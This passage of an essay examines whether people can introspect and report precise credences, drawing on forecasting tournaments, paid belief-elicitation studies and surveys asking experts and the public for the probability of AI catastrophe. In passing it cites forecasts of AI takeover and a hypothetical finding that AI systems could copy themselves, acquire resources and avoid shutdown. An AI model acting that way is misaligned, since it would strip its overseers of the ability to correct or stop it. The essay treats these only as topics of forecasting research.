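The more doubt people had, the closer their answers were to the middle. The next table gives the average answers implied by straight lines that Enke and Graeber fitted to the data. A doubt of 50% means that the person thought they had no better than an even chance of being within a point of the optimal guess.

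| Correct answer | Average answer with no doubt | Average answer with 50% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 90% | 83% | 70% |

Confident people's median answers were fairly close to the correct ones, so the averages make them look less accurate than they typically were. Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder by writing probabilities as sums, such as "(7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%" for 10%. This raised people's doubts by about half and pulled their answers further towards the middle, which suggests that difficulty causes the pull. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe the idea as people relying more on a mental default when they struggle to work out the answer.

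Enke and Graeber found the same pattern with a question about the real world. They asked 1,000 people for the chance that $100 invested in an American share index would be worth less than a certain amount a year later, and 97% had some doubt about their answer. Those with more doubt gave answers that stayed closer to 50% and varied less with how often such returns had occurred in the past.

These are doubts about the best answer, not about one's own credence. Callum, the trainee doctor, knows that he is 50% confident but doesn't think the patient's file supports 50%. He would report a lot of doubt in answer to Enke and Graeber's question, even though he knows his own credence.

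It is also unclear whether the pull towards the middle affects people's credences or only their reports, which is where the two sampling models of noisy answers differ. In April 2011, intelligence officers briefed Barack Obama on a compound in Pakistan and put the chance that Osama bin Laden was there at anywhere from 30% to 95%. Obama replied, "This is 50:50. Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." Enke and Graeber, who give this example, take his reply as a way of saying "I don't know". But Obama may really have been about 50% confident after hearing such conflicting advice, as Callum was.

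### Asking the same question again

The most direct test of whether people are reading off a stored number is to ask them twice. Evidence of this kind is thin.

Enke and Graeber gave people some of the bag problems twice, mixed in with others. People who had more doubt about their answers gave less similar answers the second time, with a correlation of 0.30. So people have some sense of how unstable their answers are, though a correlation that low leaves most of the differences unexplained. Their doubt was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.68 between the first and second time. Some of that consistency is probably temperament, since about half of the variation in doubt came from differences between people. Women reported 5 to 11 points more doubt than men on average. Two people whose answers are equally unstable may therefore report very different amounts of doubt.

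The bag problems are a limited test of memory for a credence, because anyone can redo the calculation and nobody has a long-standing opinion about which bag a computer picked. The dementia survey is a better test, because most people over 50 have presumably wondered about dementia. Of the 180 people who said they had rounded and then gave another single number, only 32% gave the same number as before. Many moved from 0, 50 or 100 to another multiple of ten. About 30% of the people who gave a range after a single number chose a range that didn't include that number.

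The survey had just invited these people to reconsider, so it isn't surprising that many did. Rounding can explain why someone would change 50 to 40, but it explains much less well why someone would say 50 and then "between 10 and 30". Either the first number was a poor report of what they thought, or a few more seconds of thought changed their mind. Neither fits the idea that those people were reading off a stored probability.

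### What rounding throws away

Stating probabilities in words instead of numbers has problems too, because readers can misunderstand the words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but their written advice to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that to mean that the odds were good.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how much information forecasters' numbers contain. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One of the 380 questions was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

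They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then made the forecasts cruder by dividing the scale into a few equal bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored everything again. With two bins, every forecast becomes either 25% or 75%.

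If the finer differences between people's numbers were meaningless, this should not have made the average score worse. The table shows how much worse it became.

| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| 7 | 2% | 0.5% | 40% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were so good to begin with. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, about 7%, gives 0.0051, which is nearly 13 times worse, though both forecasts were good. But superforecasters' less extreme forecasts also got worse when Friedman and colleagues rounded them into seven bins, by 16% for forecasts between 15% and 28% and by 7% for those between 29%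 and 42%.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters the average was 11.3, so their forecasts were informative down to differences of about nine percentage points. For a typical forecaster outside that group it was under four, or differences of about 25 points. These are cautious estimates, because a small loss is hard to detect in someone who made few forecasts. Even the best forecasters' results don't show that 12% and 14% mean different things. The forecasters seem to have known this, since about three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five.

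Another reason for caution in applying this to AI catastrophe is that the questions were short-term. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. They could see how earlier forecasts had turned out, and many had training or teammates. The uniqueness of an AI catastrophe isn't a problem in itself. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that some people regard all events as unique in some way, and they describe how to improve forecasts of one-off political events. But Nadia has no series of similar questions on which to test how many bins she should use for her own probabilities.

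### Being right about the world and being right about oneself

The tournament shows that the probabilities people state can track the world quite finely, but not that people can introspect their credences just as finely.

Suppose a forecaster is asked how likely a certain government is to fall within three months. She has no view, but she finds that 6 of 50 similar governments did, and answers 12%. That may be an excellent estimate, but it isn't a report of a credence she had before she looked, because she had none. If she had started with a hunch of 40%, the estimate would be just as good, but it would be wrong as a report of her hunch.

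A person can also become more accurate by reporting their credences *less* faithfully. Take a forecaster who has a credence of 0.95 in each of many events, of which 80% happen. If he reports his credences exactly, his average Brier score is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825

If he says 80% each time instead, because he doesn't like to sound cocksure, it is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

His forecasts improve because he has concealed his overconfidence. Conversely, someone who is irrationally terrified of flying and truthfully reports a 30% credence that the plane will crash has good self-knowledge but makes a terrible forecast.

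The rounding results are evidence against the thoroughly sceptical view that people pick their digits at random. When a superforecaster says 22% rather than 35%, something connected with the facts must be producing the difference, most likely how confident the superforecaster is at that moment. But the superforecaster may have formed that confidence only minutes earlier, perhaps from a spreadsheet.

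Friedman and colleagues also found that one hour of training, on topics such as base rates and common biases, made people's stated probabilities informative at a finer scale, as did working in a team. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no significant difference once they took forecasting skill into account. A lesson on base rates could easily help people build better credences, but it is hard to see how it could give them a clearer view of the ones they already have. The tournament results therefore don't refute Dogramaci's worry that people can't introspect the distances between their credences, since good forecasters may work out their fine distinctions rather than introspect them.

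### Simple asking and paid elicitation

A better way to test whether a number reflects someone's own confidence is to check if it predicts what that person does. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, ran this test with a two-player game in which participants stated how likely the other player was to act in certain ways. Some were simply asked, a method experimental economists call introspection. Others stated their beliefs under one of five methods, nicknamed "truth serums" in the paper, that use payments designed to make honest answers the most rewarding.

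Simple asking produced probabilities that were as accurate about the other players as those from the truth serums, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite came just as close to adding up to 100%. But the paid answers were better at predicting how the participants themselves played. The working-paper version of *Belief elicitation* reports that the five truth serums didn't differ from one another.

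So in practice, the accuracy of people's stated probabilities was not a reliable guide to how well those probabilities fit their own behaviour. One explanation is that people with nothing at stake give a plausible number without consulting the confidence that guides their choices. This would be a problem for surveys, which almost always simply ask. Another is that a payment puts people in the same frame of mind as playing the game, so they form the same view both times. The paid answer would then fit their behaviour better without being a better report of what they thought beforehand.

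Payment also causes problems of its own. A popular method is the binarized scoring rule, which Enke and Graeber used for their bag problems. The participant states a probability *g*, and can win a fixed prize. The chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *g*)² if the event happens and 1 − *g*² if it doesn't. For someone with a credence of *p*, the overall chance of winning is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*g* − *p*)²

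This is highest when *g* equals *p*, so it pays to be honest. But it pays very little. Here are the chances for someone whose credence is 10%:

| Stated probability | Chance of winning if it happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 99% | 91% |
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Saying 20% instead of 10% lowers this person's overall chance of winning by one percentage point, or ten cents on average if the prize is $10. The higher answer may even look attractive, because it nearly doubles the chance of winning in the bad case and lowers it by only three percentage points in the good case.

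Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested whether people tell the truth under this rule by asking them for probabilities they already knew. When people had clear information about the payments, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports were mostly too close to 50%. People were most truthful when the researchers did not show them the payment figures.

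In Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), people also chose directly among the payments, and most didn't choose the one that was supposed to be best for them, which suggests they misjudged the incentives. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) found that the results held up across different settings and tasks. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed the experiments on such incentives and concluded that the most popular methods discourage people from telling the truth.

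People may also care about more than the money. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people overstated their beliefs about their own performance by 18% because they liked to bet on themselves doing well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research blog post, describes a comparison of methods in which the binarized scoring rule did poorly even among people who were good with numbers. The researchers who ran the comparison argue that, for online research, simply asking people what they believe may be at least as accurate, and it costs less.

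These experiments help us think about introspection because they separate it from reporting. The participants in Danz and colleagues' study knew the probability, and many of them still stated a different one. Nadia could likewise know exactly how confident she is of an AI catastrophe and say something else. Her reward may be seeming sensible to her colleagues rather than money, and she might lose very little by stating a number nearer to theirs.

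## Surveys that ask for a probability of AI catastrophe

People who run surveys on AI catastrophe usually just ask for a number. Paying for accuracy would hardly help, since few people care about a $10 bonus that depends on what happens by 2100. Researchers can see how much the number changes when they ask the same people in a different way, or ask them again after months of argument, but they can't check the answers against events.

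### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 US college graduates, who gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

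Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed these answers in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The answers looked quite sensible at first, because the public's 2% for AI fell between the superforecasters' final median of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

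The researchers surveyed the same group again with a different form. It listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Second answer lower by a factor of |
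|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Someone with a credence of 2% who understood the second form should have written 50, because 2% is 1 in 50. But the median answer implied that AI-caused extinction was a third as likely as a random baby becoming president.

Noise alone doesn't explain this. In Costello and Watts's model, misreading one sample in 50 would turn a probability of practically zero into an average answer of 2%. But the same misreadings should also have kept the second answer near 2%.

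The institute changed two things at once, so its result doesn't show which of them mattered. People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages used for elections and the weather. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on the other. The examples could also have affected answers, either by teaching people how rare some events are or by giving them small numbers to copy.

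There is some evidence that respondents copied their answers from the list. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from it, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger isn't sure whether these people are bad at judging small probabilities or are just trying to say that the risk is very low.

If they were trying to say that, they were reporting the order of their credences. They knew that AI-caused extinction belonged at the bottom of the list, and they chose a number to fit that position. People could have arrived at 2% in much the same way, because it is almost the lowest whole percentage available. Both medians would then mean "very unlikely", and we could learn little from either about *how* unlikely people thought it was.

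This complicates the idea, suggested by Weatherson's account of credence, that Nadia should compare an AI catastrophe with lotteries, because the comparisons someone offers her may affect her answer. But comparisons can also make an answer more accurate. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. Her second answer was closer, but her first can't have been a firm credence if one fact about lightning could raise it more than fourteenfold.

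Researchers could separate the causes by asking some people for a percentage and others for a "1 in X" figure, and showing the examples to only half of each group. They could also vary the examples, showing some people mostly coin tosses and dice.

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If the experts' answers fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public's answers about AI, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000. In November 2025 another member of staff said the institute was testing framing effects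 in its newer expert panel and would publish more later.

### Naming one way it could happen

Wording has had smaller effects in surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% among researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and 10% among those asked for the probability that *human inability to control* future advanced AI systems would cause it.

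Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, since AI could also destroy humanity by doing exactly what someone told it to. But AI Impacts asked the two questions of different, randomly chosen researchers, so nobody contradicted themselves. With only about 150 answers to each question, the difference could also be due to chance.

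AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023, and the results made chance a less convincing explanation. The median was again 5% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the broad question and 10% among the 661 who answered the narrow one. A third group answered the broad question with a 100-year limit, and their median was also 5%.

The doubling looks more dramatic than it is. Many people choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents answer differently. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Still, if they had a ready credence in extinction from AI, mentioning one route to it shouldn't have raised their answers. Mentioning lost control probably gave people a specific story to imagine, and such a story can seem more likely than the general outcome that includes it.

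The same survey found a much bigger inconsistency about timing. The researchers' combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It put a 50% chance on machines being able to fully take over every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should have been no later than the first.

### Predicting other people's answers

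A question can also fail to ask for the respondent's own probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. In November 2025, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to one of its 18 questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

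Their first objection was that the slowest option wasn't slow. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress had no slower option to choose, and the label "slow" might have shifted respondents' idea of what was normal. A member of the panel's team replied that the question asked only which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The team member also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If respondents disagree that much about what a scenario describes, the same number can reflect very different expectations.

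The second objection led to a correction. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the white paper had reported these predictions as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes, the paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid".

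Suppose that Nadia is on the panel and her credence in rapid progress is 0.23. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

and this is her best answer if the institute scores her by the square of her error, as it does. If it scored her by the plain size of her error, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that is the most likely result by far. Neither number is 23%.

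Few panelists can have worked this out during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel said on the forum that he had misread the question as asking for his own probability. So nobody can tell whether a panelist who wrote 23% meant a credence or a share of the vote.

The institute's staff asked this way because they can score a prediction about the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really rapid. Karger added that even if one panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful. Those are good reasons to include the question, but anyone who wants to know what experts think should also ask them directly.

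On the long-term questions in the 2022 tournament, people gave their own probability and then separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. Their own views apparently influenced their predictions, but it would be hard to infer a person's own credence from such a prediction.

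### Four months of argument

The public's answers varied greatly with the form of the question. The tournament's participants had much longer to think but hardly changed their estimates. They argued online for four months, and the institute paid prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates found most useful. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

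| Median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | First private forecast | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the two sides fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the experts started out 12 times as worried as the superforecasters and were still about 8 times as worried at the end. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that there isn't much convergence if you care about ratios, and warns against reading too much into the experts' drop, which could be due to the news at the time. A group's median can also stay the same while half its members become more worried and the other half less.

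Karger and his colleagues then tried a smaller group of 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thinks that by the end they understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had barely moved closer together.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. Even the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

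Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI systems would be better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years, and added outcomes such as AI causing the death of at least half of humanity and a large drop in wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. So the sceptics' 0.1% was largely a view about when a catastrophe would happen. A sceptic asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, with no date given, could truthfully have said either 0.1% or 30%.

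### Newer numbers

The medians from 2022 and 2023 are still useful evidence of how people answer such questions, but AI has changed too much since then for them to show what people now think. Newer answers also show that people's estimates can change in one evening. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave people identical surveys before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, and included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards, reportedly up from 50%.

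That is far above 5%, but Kestin and Soares asked a different question, about what would result from *unimpeded* AI development. Someone who answers 70% and thinks there is an even chance that governments will step in and prevent the disaster has an overall credence of about 35%. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their median is a poor guide to what the public thinks.

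The change may not count against their self-knowledge either, since they had just heard arguments, which are supposed to change people's confidence. Some of them may instead have stayed about as worried as before but given a higher number because 70% sounded like a reasonable answer after that evening.

The expert panel should eventually be more informative about trends, because it repeats questions with the same kinds of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's first repeat of a question from its opening survey in summer 2025. But that gap is too long for testing introspection, because so much happened in AI in between that a panelist who gave a different answer may simply have changed their mind.

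### A settled credence or a remembered answer

The forecasters who held firm may have had settled credences. They may also have remembered their earlier answers, especially in the tournament, where they had defended them in front of teammates.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. This explanation doesn't involve much introspection. In support, they point out that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so neither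 side has an obvious reason to change its view.

Memory can't be the whole story, because some forecasters could also say what would change their number. The sceptics in the smaller project gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, they said, their probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. For these answers to be coherent, their probability if it *didn't* happen, *x*, must satisfy

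0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

which makes *x* about 0.09%. They should therefore hardly move if the evaluator finds nothing, which is what one would expect of people who never thought the finding likely. Someone who had only memorised "0.1%" would have had no idea what to say about the evaluator. In Pearl's sense, the sceptics were sure of their number, though they may have worked all this out during the project.

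The gap between 0.1% and 25% is too large to come from rounding, and both groups had thought about the question for weeks. The sceptics were surely much less confident of a catastrophe by 2100 than the concerned group was. But it would be rash to say that a sceptic's credence was 0.1% rather than 0.01%. Those numbers differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the public's answers show how easily people can move between tiny probabilities when the form of the survey changes.

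Asking experts to answer in the "1 in X" form wouldn't settle the matter by itself. An expert who remembers saying 3% can convert that to "1 in 33" without consulting their confidence, and the two answers would look consistent. The college graduates didn't convert their first answers, so they had either forgotten them or didn't feel bound by them.

Comparisons with dice or coins have the same weakness, because a person who remembers answering 3% can work out that a catastrophe is less likely than rolling a six. Comparisons with events that have no known odds would be harder to answer from memory. Researchers could ask whether an AI catastrophe by 2100 is more or less likely than a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a hundred million people, without asking for any numbers. If an expert ranked the events in the same order several months apart, and the order matched the percentages they gave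 on another occasion, that would be better evidence of a settled credence than a second answer of 3%.

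## First-person reports from people asked for their probability of AI catastrophe

Many real people have described what happens when someone asks them Nadia's question. They usually call the answer their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who write about AI risk online and are used to putting probabilities on things, so they aren't typical. Their reports are fairly good evidence of how a number seems to the person giving it, including whether it came to mind or had to be worked out. They are much weaker evidence that the impression is right, because people can be sincere and still mistaken, as the shoppers were when they explained why they had chosen a pair of stockings.

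### Different numbers on different days

People often ask Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to keep AI systems under control, for the probability of a really bad outcome. In 2023 he published answers to several versions of the question:

- AI takes over: 22%
- most humans die within 10 years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%
- humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way within those 10 years: 46%

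Christiano's 22% looks precise only because it is the sum of two guesses. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7% to a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He told readers to treat all his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", a joke that, taken literally, would leave about three distinguishable values between 10% and 100%.

He also said that he gives different numbers on different days, perhaps 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes this is because he has considered new evidence, but normally it is because the numbers are "an imprecise quantification of my belief that changes from day to day". This could mean either that his belief changes or that his belief stays the same while his attempts to quantify it change.

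A commenter took the second reading and asked whether Christiano's answers were samples from a distribution around a "true" credence, much as in the sampling models. If so, the commenter suggested, he could report their average or the range they usually fall in. But the answers alone can't show whether he has a steady credence that he reads inaccurately or a confidence that itself fluctuates.

Coherence gives some reason to prefer the steady credence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay on AI risk, explains that coherent people can't think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double. Their present credence has to equal the credence they expect to have later, on average. Someone at 33% who saw a 60% chance of moving to 66% would expect an average of at least 0.6 × 66%, or about 40%, so their credence should already be at least that high.

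So a move from one third to two thirds can have a probability of at most 1/2. The same goes for the move back, since the person's credence that there *won't* be a catastrophe then doubles. The probability of making five complete round trips is therefore at most

(1/2 × 1/2)⁵ = 1/1,024

Christiano seems to regard swings of this size as routine. His credence may really be swinging, which would make it badly incoherent, but unsteady reporting would also explain his answers.

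Carlsmith mentions a third explanation, which the researcher Katja Grace suggested to him. People can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which considerations come to mind. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he wonders what the argument was again. It sounds like his confidence really changes without any new evidence. If so, the average of his answers would describe his confidence on a typical day rather than a credence he has every day.

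### A head and a gut that disagree

Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about AI risk, in 2013. He later came to think the arguments were strong, but he writes that the danger still felt abstract and that at a gut level he still expected things to stay normal.

In a report in 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance to people developing the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these figures imply that, if such AI arrived, the probability of catastrophe would be

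0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

Carlsmith then imagined facing a machine that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he expected to be much more scared than his 8% estimate warranted. He soon more than doubled the estimate. He considers whether new evidence could justify such a big change, and acknowledges that he may have been wrong before.

Carlsmith's 5% may have misreported a higher credence, which the exercise then brought out. Gertler's worry about timing suggests that the exercise might instead have raised Carlsmith's credence. Carlsmith's account doesn't settle this, partly because he treats his gut feeling as evidence he can accept or reject, rather than as his credence itself. He gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will feel much more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. With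 AI, Carlsmith decided to trust the fear he expected to feel. If he had decided otherwise, he would have published a different number, even though his gut feeling was the same.

He is also wary of numbers that people produce under pressure. In a dialogue he made up, someone is asked for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say "very low", then, when pressed, 1 in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. The second number is ten billion times the first, but nobody would say that the person had become much more confident. The graduates whose median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million may have been in a similar position.

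### Declining to give a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, wishes people would stop exchanging these probabilities. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints his argument. He objects that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how AI will go, and that most people lack the training to give a meaningful number. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

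His objection about introspection is that forcing intuitions into rough log-odds may "do violence to your own mind", and he says he doesn't make his own mind think that way. Log-odds are the logarithms of the odds, a scale on which the step from 1% to 10% is as big as the one from 50% to about 92%.

Yudkowsky does have a degree of confidence, since he plainly thinks a catastrophe is very likely if people keep building more powerful AI. His remark suggests that this confidence doesn't come to him as a number and that he would have to convert it into one, which fits Carruthers's idea of a rough, non-numerical sense of likelihood. He explains why he avoids converting it, but doesn't describe a time when doing so distorted what he thought. One commenter had never seen him argue at length that the conversion does damage, and thought that numbers help people check whether their views are consistent.

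Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his probability of AI catastrophe. One of his reasons was "I am not particularly confident in my answer". Another was that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are. The words "my answer" suggest that he had a number, or could have produced one, and didn't want to share it, so recording his refusal as "no opinion" would probably be a mistake.

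Another commenter does come up with numbers to summarize their thoughts, but doesn't usually keep track of them. They pay attention to a number only if they get about the same one several times, which is in effect the psychologists' repetition test applied to themselves.

In a 2024 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a different reason for refusing. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk and said only that it isn't zero. He argued that nobody knows, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the field, disagree. That is a reason to doubt that anyone knows the objective chance, but Hassabis can still know how confident he is, as Callum did.

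In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't really know how worried he *ought* to be. He sounds much surer about how worried he has been, and says that until recently climate change always worried him more. This comparison ranks his worries without giving numbers, and worry depends on more than likelihood.

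### People who say they have a definite belief

After a LessWrong post called p(doom) a dumb meme, several readers defended it. One replied that they did have a belief about the probability that AI will kill everyone, and that they had already factored in whatever they might do about it.

Another, a forecaster, said that when their number rose from 70% to 80%, they thought harder about whether they were doing the most useful work they could. When it fell from 80% to 60%, they felt more confident that their work could succeed. Then they wondered whether it was the other way around. This person seems quite sure what their number is but unsure whether it affects their feelings about their work or results from them. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this uncertainty about cause.

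Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their probability of AI catastrophe on his interview show *Doom Debates*, also replied to the post, with a modest defence of the question. He thinks an answer may yield only about one bit of useful information, as much as the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It shows whether a guest is between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. If everyone were inside that range, he says, arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time.

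As an example, Shapira cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who said over 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who said under 0.1%. Neither needed fine introspection to know which side he was on. Shapira's defence therefore requires people to report little more than Dogramaci thinks they honestly can, which is that their confidence is low, high or roughly fifty-fifty.

### One person's calculations

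Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published an unusually full record of his numbers. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, went through 11 claims that would undermine the case for doom, such as that human-level AI isn't coming by 2040. He gave most of them a probability and combined these into an overall figure of 30.63%. He then lowered it with three factors, one for humanity's record of surviving predicted disasters, one for the low estimates of superforecasters, and one for the apparent calm of AI developers and senior officials:

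30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 2.76%

Robins admitted that his earlier number, somewhere between 1% and 5%, had come mostly from "vibes", and he noticed that the result fell right in the middle of that range. A commenter pointed out that the three factors had mostly determined the result, and guessed that he might have chosen different ones if the first part had come out differently.

After reading research on misbehaving AI systems, Robins soon raised the first figure to about 37.5% and the final one to 3.38%. Shapira then interviewed him in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* and asked him to forget the maths, close his eyes and let his intuition answer. Robins said 3%. He saw that this could look like motivated reasoning, but thought his intuition had come from weighing these factors all along.

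Over the next half hour, Shapira persuaded Robins to weaken the factors, which raised the calculated figure to 8%. Shapira then said he would count anyone above 5% as more or less sane on the subject, and asked Robins about his intuition again. Robins replied that his gut feeling was "still" about 5%.

Robins's figure had been 3% half an hour earlier. He may not be able to feel the difference between 3% and 5%, or the conversation may have made him slightly more worried. He may also have picked up the 5% that Shapira had just mentioned. His report isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and the word "still" suggests that he hadn't noticed any change.

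He also gave 95% error bars for his number, from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%. These make more sense as Pearl's kind of uncertainty, about where better information might move his estimate. They can hardly be limits on how confident he was at that moment, because someone with a gut estimate of 3% isn't wondering whether he is 90% sure of doom.

By August 2026 the result was very different. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, put his "inside view", the figure from his own assessment of the claims, at 42.22%. He dropped two of the old factors as mistakes. For the remaining one, he took a weighted average with the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050:

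0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

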